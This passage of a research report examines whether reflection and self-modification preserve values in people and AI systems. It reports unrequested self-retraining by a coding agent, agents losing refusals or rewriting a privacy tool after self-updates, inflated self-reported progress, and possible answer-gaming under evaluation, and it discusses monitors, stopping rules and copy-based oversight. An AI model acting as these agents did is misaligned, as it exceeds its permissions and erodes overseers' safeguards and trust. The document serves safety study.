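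The cases weaken the assumption that later judgements deserve more trust, because many of the people who went wrong, including experienced meditators, felt that they had gained insight. Later judgements can still be better, as Taylor's was when she recognized her delusions. She had recovered by then and could say what had been false, which is much better evidence than the fact that this judgement came later.

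A breakdown in one person is weak evidence about whether sound reflectors would converge. The order effects in philosophers' judgements are much more relevant to that question. But the cases do give a reason not to treat agreement as proof that people are reflecting soundly, because some of Leverage's staff came to agree that harmful mental objects were spreading among them.

It is less safe to assume that errors get corrected when the correction has to come from the same mind, as with the man who thought his retreat was a test, or from people who share its theory. Correction worked better when something outside the practice could contradict the mistaken belief, as when the meditator with an absurd plan for a job went home. A simulated deliberator has no home to return to, so its designers would have to give it some other contact with ordinary life and keep it from explaining away what it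 finds there.

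## Do AI systems keep their values when they reflect on or rewrite themselves?

Researchers can copy an AI system before it changes itself and compare the copy with the changed version, which they can't do with a person who goes on a meditation retreat. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can already rewrite the instructions they follow, add to their own memories and train on material they have produced. Long before anyone could test such systems, theorists argued that an AI would protect its values whatever else it changed about itself.

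### Why an agent might protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. Suppose an AI wants to preserve as many books as possible, and could alter itself to care about paintings instead. It expects to save 1,000 books if it keeps its goal, and 100 books and a great many paintings if it changes. It has to compare these futures using the goal it has now, and by that goal the paintings count for nothing, so it leaves itself alone. If U is its present goal and V the new one, it will change only if

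E[U | adopt V] > E[U | keep U]

and an agent that pursues V will usually achieve less of U than one that pursues U. People would refuse the pill that makes them approve of murder for the same reason. There are exceptions. If someone reliably promised to save 5,000 books in return for the change, the AI would accept.

The argument assumes that the agent has an explicit goal and can predict what it would do after the change. It isn't clear that a language model meets either condition. Its goal isn't written out in its weights. Gorbachev also argues in *Compound Agents Agenda* that we don't know which "self" such an agent would try to preserve. It might be the weights, the instructions, the memory or the character that users talk to.

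*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment in which a coding agent had a routine maintenance job. Nobody told the agent to train anything, but it retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and future instances of itself. It may have expected the new model to share its aims, or it may not have treated the model as part of itself. Such training can remove refusals that a model has learned, so an agent could lose a safeguard without meaning to.

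### The trouble with smarter successors

An agent's future behavior is hardest to predict when a change makes the agent smarter. If you could foresee every move a stronger chess player would make, you would play as well as they do. An agent therefore can't check a smarter successor by working out everything the successor will do, and needs some general reason to trust it.

One idea is that both should act only when they can prove an action safe. The agent then needs to establish, for any action a:

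if system T proves that a is safe, then a is safe

where T is the set of axioms and rules that both of them use. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system of this kind can prove the statement about a only if it can already prove that a is safe. The agent can't give a blanket guarantee for actions it hasn't examined, and those are the ones for which it wanted a smarter successor. It could vouch for a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor could only vouch for one that was weaker still. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013.

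The obstacle shows that even an agent with a perfectly clear goal may have to take a risk when it improves itself, and that wanting to keep its goal doesn't ensure that it will. It doesn't show that smarter successors are dangerous, because an agent could rely on testing, as engineers do for many machines they trust without proofs.

### Motives an agent might discard

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI's motives are unlikely to be so clear, because training will leave them tangled. Like Omohundro, they expect an AI to judge changes to itself by its present preferences, but some of those preferences may conflict with others.

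Curiosity is their main example. An impulse to explore is useful to a mind that can't calculate what a piece of information is worth. Once an AI can calculate this, it may notice that the impulse is a crude substitute for the calculation and remove the impulse. Humans in the same position would often keep their curiosity because they have become fond of it. People even become attached to the drive to the supermarket, which they first made only to buy food. An AI may not form such attachments.

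Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why intelligence wouldn't fix the result. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions has a reason to improve, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will find, on reflection, that wanting them leads to more of them, so by its own standard it has nothing to correct.

The argument shows that reflection could remove a motive that humans hoped an AI would keep, but not how often this would happen. Human writing includes a great deal about people who love learning for its own sake, and a model trained on it might have picked up that love along with the impulse to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this is a hope about how training turns out. Experiments can test a small part of that hope.

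### Models that write their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models edit their own system prompts, the standing text a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, wrote a draft, and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It could then adopt the draft, discard it, or declare itself finished. If it adopted the draft, it started another round, with a usual limit of 20 rounds.

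The model had no assigned goal in a third of the 54 runs. In another third, its task was to make itself happier, and in the rest, to make itself better in whatever sense it chose.

| Model | Runs it ended itself | Drafts discarded | Blind test: new prompt better / old better / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
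| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Both Claude models always stopped, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only 11 per cent of its runs. Stroganov extended one of the other runs by hand to 101 rounds, and it still hadn't finished. At round 50 of that run, GPT-4o announced a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly replaced adjectives such as "Enhanced" with others such as "Unbounded". When Gemini tried to become happier, it gave itself a series of characters, each of which found fault with the one before. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, then returned to the Weaver a few rounds later.

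The models stated much the same values throughout. In most runs of every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity already appeared in the first prompt it wrote, and no model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model later dropped its terms for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter prompt no longer mentions helpfulness, though Sonnet may well have remained helpful.

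Stroganov used the blind test to check whether the edits had improved anything. He took questions that a model had used to test its drafts and generated fresh answers under the old prompt and the new one. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. Its choice counted only if it picked the same answer when the order was reversed. GPT-4o never showed a consistent preference, and GPT-5.1 preferred answers from its old prompt more often than answers from its new one. Most of the Claude models' successes came from their first edit. Of their six later edits, two were judged better, two worse and two indistinguishable.

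Each model judged itself, so a model might have made an improvement it couldn't see, but it would then have had no good grounds for announcing one. A model that treats every change of wording as progress also can't apply London and Mohseni's rule for when to stop reflecting. None of the models considered that two test conversations might differ by chance.

These results provide little evidence about whether the models' deeper values would survive. The models edited prompts while their weights stayed the same, so the same trained dispositions were behind the first prompt and the hundredth. The analysis of values also covered only the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Each model had only three runs of each kind, and the models are fairly old, released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

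Naam (2026) reports a similar result from November 2026 in *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*. When allowed to edit the documents that set out their guiding principles, all the models tested added rules about being honest and protecting people. They also gave more weight to the wellbeing of users and society than to that of the company that made them. This is somewhat encouraging, but adding a rule to a document doesn't show that a model would follow it.

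Some developers hope that a model's endorsement will help keep its values stable. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes values that the company wants its Claude models to have and hopes they will come to see as their own. According to an outside summary also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic showed the document to several models and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview said yes every time, Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48 per cent of its answers, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 16 per cent. But Anthropic also uses the document in training, and that training could have produced both the values and the approval.

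### Self-criticism without new information

GPT-4o's behavior over 101 rounds may be an example of a more general problem. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models to improve their own answers in 144 sequences of ten rounds each, covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the model had only its previous answer to work from. In the other half, it also got one outside check at the third round, such as a calculation or a fact to verify.

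DeVilling describes each round as

Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, E)

where Sₙ is the model's state after round n and E is any new evidence. Without evidence, the model keeps applying the same procedure to its own output, and the prediction is that its answers will change less and less. They did. On a scale where 0 means identical text, the average change fell from 0.193 in the first rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, a drop of 55 per cent. The drop was 84 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, 59 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 37 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

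The models settled on the answers they already had, even when those answers were wrong. On the arithmetic and coding tasks, where answers could be checked, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly as the answers stopped changing. Armstrong worried that moral reflection could end too early in a similar way.

The single outside check increased the amount of change by 28 per cent, from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after. This helped break the repetition, but larger changes aren't necessarily improvements, and DeVilling reports no gain in accuracy from the check. The models also date from 2024 and were revising answers to set tasks, not their values. The safest conclusion is that repeated self-criticism can stop producing changes without having corrected anything.

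### Drift in long conversations

Two copies of a model can also lead each other into behavior that neither would show alone. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90 per cent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to near-wordless symbols. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish, the interviewer likens this "spiritual bliss" state to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. It may arise because each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed.

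Less exotic versions of this seem to be common. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Debates between copies of one model started out alike and ended in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, some were much more influential than others. Claude Haiku's partners tended to pick up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. These are mostly changes of style, and a model can adopt its partner's style without adopting its values.

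*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in three models with public weights that distinguishes the usual helpful assistant from other characters a model can play, then tracks that pattern through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models' activity stayed close to the assistant pattern when they helped with code or writing. It moved away when a simulated user was in emotional distress, or discussed the nature of AI and pressed the models to reflect on themselves. Models whose activity had moved further away were also more likely to answer a harmful request.

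This looks similar to what happened in the human groups that did worse when they spent their days examining one another. But a model's position depended mainly on the latest message and hardly at all on its earlier position. That suggests a change of subject would bring the model back, whereas the meditators' difficulties often lasted more than a year.

Other tests show little drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play characters with set values and talk to one another repeatedly. Even with the least stable model, at most 6.4 per cent of the characters changed their position. In *Model vs. User* (2026), by contrast, one model expressed a value strongly in its first reply, then softened it to move closer to what the user seemed to favour. The two results are compatible because playing a character consistently and standing up to a user are different skills.

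Newer models are also better at sticking to an assigned goal. In *Technical Report* (2025), every agent tested drifted from its goal under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which had to maximize profits on a simulated stock market while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. All of them except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps.

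Several models lost their goal when they took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its record of bad decisions. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal, and in a harder version of the test only GPT-5.1 did. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed a model's instructions after it had pursued profit for 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. So a model can appear to have a stable goal when it is only continuing a pattern. Omohundro's agent, by contrast, keeps its goal because it has compared the alternatives, and it would behave differently if the comparison favored an alternative.

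### Changes that outlast a conversation

Agents that update themselves carry the changes into later tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested became less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself, though the training was meant to improve skills such as coding and planning. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers followed over 200 training steps. After training itself, one computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful requests and no longer avoided fraudulent websites.

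Memory alone can have a similar effect. A coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved the strategies that had succeeded. Afterwards it refused only 54.4 per cent. Shao and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with good reviews, so it began offering refunds nobody had asked for. The agent had learned a shortcut that worked in one situation and used it in another, which it could do without acquiring a new value.

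*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of mistake in more recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna. The agents worked as personal assistants and could revise their own instructions, memory or tools as they went. One agent rewrote a tool that hid sensitive details by default so that it hid them only on request. Updating raised the share of test tasks the agents completed from 36 to 47 per cent.

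In the main results, agents that had updated themselves failed 43.9 per cent of 720 safety tests, while unchanged copies failed none. This gap exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had searched for tests that the updated agent would fail and its unchanged copy would pass. Across all 3,435 tests they tried during the search, updated agents failed 32 per cent and unchanged ones 24 per cent. That difference is too large to be chance, but these rates also come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often an ordinary assistant goes wrong.

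Undoing a change to an agent may not undo its effects. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes agents that received a new description of themselves and then built up memories under it. When the researchers restored the old description, the agents' answers stayed almost as far from their original answers as they had been under the new one. The memories might have preserved the change, but the test mainly measured wording, so it can't show that anything like a value had changed.

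Reflection can also make a change harder to see. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports on a model that researchers deliberately trained on harmful examples. When it answered immediately, its share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest was 21 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on harmless examples. When it first reasoned for a few sentences, the gap was only 5 points. The reasoning may have let better dispositions determine the answer, or it may have helped the model identify which answer would look good. If the second is true, asking a model for its considered opinion, as Stroganov's experiment in effect did, is a poor way to find out what it will do without reasoning first.

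### How far the comparison with people goes

Some of the human problems have close counterparts in these experiments. GPT-4o's claims of progress resemble the meditator's certainty about a plan that seemed absurd after the retreat. The copies of Claude that amplified each other's enthusiasm resemble the colleagues at Leverage who took each other's impressions as confirmation. In each case, the agreement or sense of improvement came from inside the process, and no outside test checked whether anything had improved.

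The causes are much less alike. Models don't lose sleep, take drugs or depend on a group for housing, and whatever they may or may not feel, GPT-4o's prose was as fluent after 101 rounds as after ten. That isn't evidence that a person could reflect for that long without harm, and the human breakdowns don't show that a model would break down. The closest parallel to a breakdown in the AI experiments is an agent that refuses less or becomes less cautious while getting better at its work. This is almost the reverse of what happened to Mill, who kept his principles but lost the will to act on them.

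Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of the convergence hoped for in CEV than agreement between people would be. Six models from four companies all wrote that they valued honesty, but the companies had trained them on much of the same writing and wanted them all to be honest, so their starting points hardly differed. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-editing, each one's answers were closer to its own final prompts than to any other model's, so the models had mostly written down what training had already given them.

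Christiano's simulated deliberator would combine the two cases. Since it is software, its designers could save a copy at the start and later ask that copy what it thought of the latest conclusions. But it also emulates a human, so it could become frightened, lonely or obsessed in ways that these experiments on language models would not reveal.

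## Which safeguards and monitoring does the evidence support?

Saving a copy of a simulated person is a useful safeguard only if someone has decided what to ask the copy and what to do if it objects. Groups of real people need to make similar decisions. The safeguards for idealized reflection are still proposals. Researchers have tested a few safeguards for real people, mostly in short meditation courses, but the aim was to protect participants' wellbeing rather than preserve their values.

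| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly about harm | Problems that people don't mention | Studies show that it finds more problems, not that it prevents them |
| Stopping rules | Leaders who carry on despite warning signs | Some trials use them, but their effect is unknown |
| Screening and preparation | Unsuitable or unprepared participants | Limited tests in eight-week courses |
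| Money and housing outside the group | People who can't afford to leave | Individual cases |
| Outside tasks and critics | Mistakes that everyone in the group shares | Individual cases, and experiments on group discussion |
| Small steps with a fixed limit | Gradual change that the original person would reject | Thought experiments |
| Copies that check one another | Damage that the reflector can't see | Comparisons of AI agents; only proposals for human minds |
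| CEV's rules on objections and shutdown | Strange or chaotic extrapolated wishes | Only proposals |

### Asking about harm

According to Lindahl and colleagues, more than three-quarters of meditation studies as of 2017 relied on participants to report adverse effects unprompted, a method that may find fewer than one in twenty of them. People keep quiet because they are ashamed or want to please the teacher. If they speak up, a teacher or therapist may tell them that feeling worse is a sign of progress.

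Britton and colleagues (2021) used a more thorough method in *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs*. After 96 people had taken an eight-week course combining meditation with cognitive therapy, an independent interviewer asked them about 44 kinds of experience, whether meditation had caused each one, how long it lasted, how it felt and whether it interfered with their lives. Fifty-eight per cent reported an unpleasant effect, and 37 per cent reported an effect that made it harder to function. For 6 per cent, the impairment lasted more than a month.

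The participants also answered one open-ended question about bad experiences. Brown University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful* (2021) reports that this question underestimated the true rate by 70 per cent. The general question in Goldberg's survey also undercounted, but it missed only about a third of the people affected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes similar undercounting across medicine and warns that studies with different detection methods may not be comparable.

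Monitoring should cover functioning as well as distress. Some of the meditators felt detached or emotionally flat. This can be a relief to someone who has been very anxious, but the detachment tended to predict more serious and lasting impairment. A monitor could therefore ask whether a person still sees her friends. Asking the friends would help too, since members of the Stanford encounter groups noticed many casualties that the leaders missed.

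Direct questions also pick up problems that the practice didn't cause. Everyone in Britton's study took some version of the course, so the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't. In the second app trial by Beloborodova and colleagues, people who skipped the meditations reported problems about as often as people who did them. Researchers can account for this by asking a comparison group the same questions, which makes a study larger and more expensive.

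Even a careful trial can miss a rare harm, as the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out. If a practice causes psychosis in one person in 200, a trial with 100 meditators has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no cases. *Leveraging meditation research for the study of psychedelic-related adverse effects* (2024) suggests that psychedelic researchers may also be undercounting harm and could learn from meditation research.

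### Deciding beforehand when to stop

Emily Crotteau's list of symptoms at Leverage's 2018 safety meeting was good monitoring. But the staff had not agreed on what to do if such a list got long, so the decision fell to Geoff Anders, who wanted to continue. With a stopping rule, a group decides when to stop before anyone has a reason to argue about it.

Clinical trials already use simple safeguards. Baer and colleagues describe trials in which anyone who reports suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire is referred to a doctor, whatever the meditation teacher thinks. They also describe a five-level scale that a group could use for less obvious cases: (1) mild events with no consequences, (2) distressing events, (3) events that need countermeasures, (4) lasting harm, and (5) hospital treatment or danger to life. A group might agree to change the practice at level 2, stop it for that person at level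 3, and stop it for everyone at level 4.

A group can also agree to stop after a set number of cases. Suppose 20 people practise together, and each normally has a 1 per cent chance per month of becoming unable to work for a week. They will stop if this happens to two or more people in the same month. If the practice is harmless and the cases are independent, they will stop by mistake in about 1.7 per cent of months, or roughly once every five years. If the practice raises each person's risk to 10 per cent, they have about a 61 per cent chance of stopping in the first month.

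These rules will sometimes interrupt a practice that is harmless or even valuable. People who love the practice may also hide their symptoms to keep it going, so an outsider should count the symptoms. We don't know how much harm such rules prevent in intensive groups. The case for them rests mainly on what happened without them and on how small a burden they impose.

### Screening, dose and a way out

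According to Baer and colleagues, mindfulness courses usually exclude people with psychosis, suicidal thoughts, severe depression, substance dependence or a recent crisis such as a bereavement. But strict screening would turn away some of the people who benefit most. When researchers combined trials with more than 1,200 patients at risk of another episode of depression, those with more severe symptoms gained more from the course. Some teachers have adapted courses for people with psychosis by shortening the meditations and talking participants through them, so that long silences don't leave them absorbed in their symptoms.

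Screening by psychiatric history would have missed many of the meditators who developed delusion-like ideas, because such a history was about as common among meditators who didn't develop them. In the app trials, people who were depressed, anxious or lonely at the start reported more problems, perhaps because they had more to report.

Preparation might help. In a pilot study of a course for people at risk of suicide, the most vulnerable participants were the most likely to drop out. The researchers then extended the interview before the course from 60 to 90 minutes so that they could discuss the likely difficulties with each person. The dropout rate was 30 per cent before the change and 18 per cent in the next trial. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two interviews, and a lower dropout rate isn't always good, because leaving is one of the ways people protect themselves.

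There is little evidence on how the amount of meditation affects the risk of harm. Baer and colleagues say it is unknown whether practicing at the upper end of the range these courses recommend can be harmful. *Unwanted effects*, a survey of meditators, found that problems were more frequent in long individual sessions, though people who meditate alone for a long time may differ from others in many ways. The first app trial randomly assigned students to one 20-minute session a day or two 10-minute sessions and found no difference in distress, but this is too little meditation to draw conclusions about retreats. *Adverse or therapeutic?* suggests that lengthening sessions gradually and letting participants compare experiences might prevent harm, but does not present this as a finding.

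Rest is easier to recommend, given the results of the insomnia trial and the number of meditators whose difficulties eased when they practised less. A retreat that allowed eight hours in bed would have less time for practice, and some people would find it less intense than they wanted.

People also need to be able to manage without the group, which some of Leverage's researchers could not do. A group can make leaving easier by paying people in money instead of housing and encouraging them to keep friends outside the project. These measures would make the group less close and probably more expensive to run. It also helps if leaving doesn't count as failure. In the Association for Psychological Science's article on side effects, Van Dam says that if meditation isn't working for someone, it may just be a bad match.

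Support should continue after someone leaves or finishes a course. Ofori Ward and colleagues cite some evidence that adverse effects are more common after the initial instruction, when people have less contact with teachers and other students. An interview on the last day would miss these later effects.

### Tasks and critics from outside

A group can agree on something false, as some of Leverage's staff did about harmful mental objects. Members who share the false belief won't catch it through their own monitoring, but a critic who doesn't accept the group's theory might. Leverage's cryptocurrency team fared better, which suggests that work on an outside task might also expose the error.

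Critics are most useful before an experiment, when they can help decide what result would count against the theory. For example, Nevin Freeman proposed a wall test for body readers at Leverage. If he and the reader had agreed beforehand on the number of trials and the pass mark, neither could have explained away the result.

The Finnish experiment on like-minded groups suggests that moderators and discussion rules may help too, although no participant's home or livelihood depended on the outcome.

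Outsiders may mistake an unfamiliar experience for an illness or dismiss a good idea because it sounds odd. A group that works on dangerous information may have good reasons for secrecy, but it could still give one or two trusted outsiders full access, provided they don't depend on the group for money and can talk to members alone.

### Gandhi and the pills

For idealized reflection, Christiano favours small steps in which each version of a person endorses the next in advance, so the process doesn't rely on approval after the fact. People who are busy averting a catastrophe or competing with one another are in a poor position to work out what is good. They could imagine a version of themselves without those pressures and reasonably trust it more than themselves, including on how to idealize further.

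Christiano doesn't think this solves everything. Once a few steps have dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems, people still have to decide which further changes are improvements. Even early steps can shift the balance between someone's conflicting desires. A more cautious version is to list all the possible changes, start with those that look good from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep, and leave anything hard to reverse until later.

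Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* uses a thought experiment about Gandhi to show how a person can approve every change to his values and still end up with values he would have rejected at the start. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer. But if someone offered him a large sum to take a pill that made him only 1 per cent less opposed to killing, he would accept, because he could do a lot of good with the money. He would then be slightless opposed to killing when he considered the next pill.

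Some invented numbers make the trap clearer. Say the money for each pill does 10 units of good. By Gandhi's original standards, the first pill does 0.3 units of harm, the second 0.6, and pill number n does 0.3n, because he becomes more dangerous as he loses his scruples. Each pill also removes 1 per cent of his original concern about that harm. When he considers pill n, the harm seems to him to be

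0.3n × (1 − (n − 1)/100)

This never exceeds 7.65, so he takes every pill. After a hundred pills, he no longer minds the harm, but by his original standards he has done 1,515 units of it and gained 1,000 units of good.

With his original values, Gandhi would stop after 33 pills, because the 34th does 10.2 units of harm for 10 units of good. He can set that limit before he starts, but by the time he reaches it, he has lost a third of his concern, and the harm from the next pill seems to be only 6.8 units. He therefore needs someone else to hold the remaining pills.

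Alexander recommends choosing a limit that stands out, which he calls a Schelling fence after the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, he always wants to play a computer game for ten more minutes, so early in the evening he can decide to stop at midnight. Stopping at ten past twelve would be nearly as good, but after midnight no other stopping time is as obvious.

A fixed limit protects against value drift without requiring the later self to notice the drift. However, the limit will usually be somewhat arbitrary, and real people can't predict how they will change as exactly as Gandhi, who knows what each pill does. A meditator, for example, can't know how much the next retreat will affect her ambition. She could limit things she can measure, such as hours of practice or months away from work, but these are only rough guides to how much her values have changed.

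### Copies that check one another

A simulated person could leave an unchanged copy in charge of the limit. The copy would review each proposed change, or the person who had already made it, and could stop the process. Unlike Gandhi after 33 pills, the copy would still have all the original concerns. But it may not understand what its successor has learned, and a much cleverer successor might talk it into almost anything.

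Several copies of an agent could also reflect separately, reading the same arguments in different orders. This would directly test path dependence, which can't be done with a single person. Agreement would be encouraging, though the copies could all have inherited the same fault. AI researchers have already made simpler comparisons and found that some agents became less cautious than their unchanged copies while getting better at their work.

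Another proposal is to have copies of the agent explore dangerous ideas while a supervisor waits outside. The copies enter a locked room, think through an idea and write down their conclusion. The supervisor reads it only if every copy passes a lie-detector test while denying that the idea has harmed its judgement. This test would catch a copy that knows something has gone wrong, but not one that sincerely mistakes the damage for insight.

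Adding explorers may add little protection if they are copies of the same person, because copies have the same blind spots. Suppose each of ten copies has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that an argument is corrupting them. If their chances were independent, at least one would notice 97 per cent of the time. But if one copy misses the problem, the others probably will too, so the chance that at least one notices could be close to 30 per cent. Explorers with different personalities would be a better check, but they might also reject a change that the original person would have been right to make.

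### When "no" counts for more than "yes"

Yudkowsky's rules for CEV address a different risk, that an AI acts on the wishes of future selves who have become strange. The AI needs more agreement for actions that would rule out more possible futures. A few warnings may be enough for it to prevent a particular disaster, since that leaves nearly every other future open, but building a particular kind of society closes off almost everything else and requires much broader agreement. As extrapolated wishes become less predictable, less consistent or harder for people today to understand, the AI discounts requests more steeply than warnings.

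These rules would make it hard for a future self with an inexplicable passion for patterns of light to fill the world with them. The rules would offer less protection against a loss of interest like Mill's. If people's extrapolated selves no longer cared about anything, they wouldn't object to anything, so the AI would receive no warnings. Frightened or paranoid selves might object to every improvement.

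Under Yudkowsky's proposal, if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open and either call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. He wants people to be able to see that the process has failed. But shutting down could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky expected many less careful AI projects, which would presumably continue while the careful one waited.

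### Should the past have a veto?

A serious drawback of these safeguards is that they protect bad values as well as good ones. If Gandhi were replaced by a slave owner, and each pill made him 1 per cent less attached to slavery, he too could set a limit while he still had his original values, and give the remaining pills to a friend who shared those values. The safeguard would work as intended, so he would go on owning slaves.

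Yudkowsky faces this problem when he considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who could only approve or reject the future CEV was about to produce. He asks how Americans in 1800 would have judged the America of 2000. Some would have welcomed the end of slavery, but even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. He thinks something about a good future is bound to horrify us too.

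One of Yudkowsky's test cases is a future in which people let babies develop into strange new kinds of mind because they think it wrong to force the babies to become ordinary humans. The Last Judge would see weeping parents and read the philosophers' justifications, then have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky thinks the philosophers would be wrong, but he admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get them all right.

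*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly argues that if a small group, such as AI developers, has to make a decision that affects everyone's future, it should avoid locking in the moral opinions of any group, including present-day humanity. Yudkowsky also worried that protective rules are easier to add to a system than to remove. But his general rule was to trust nothing, including the process, until you have seen that it works better than you do.

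How strict a guard should be depends on how bad the mistakes are. Imagine ten proposed changes, of which eight are improvements worth 1 unit each and two do h units of harm each. Without a guard, the total is 8 − 2h. A guard that blocks 90 per cent of the harmful changes and 40 per cent of the good ones leaves 4.8 − 0.2h. The guard is worth having only if

4.8 − 0.2h > 8 − 2h

which means that h must be greater than about 1.8. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation suggests being strict about changes that can do great or permanent damage and lenient about those that people can undo.

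If a change is reversible, the unchanged copy might be allowed to delay it and ask for an explanation, but not to forbid it. The copy could check whether its successor still understands the old values, as Franklin-Hall's test requires, without insisting that the successor keep them. A former slave owner would pass this test because he could easily explain why he once wanted slaves and why he was wrong. If a change is irreversible, a full veto may be worthwhile, even though it would delay some moral progress until the unchanged copy could understand it.

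It isn't always obvious which changes are reversible. A person who trains herself out of ambition could perhaps train herself back into it, but she may no longer want to. An arrangement that lets her return to her old life should therefore schedule a trial return, say three months back at work, so that she can find out whether she was right to give up her ambition even if she doesn't miss it.
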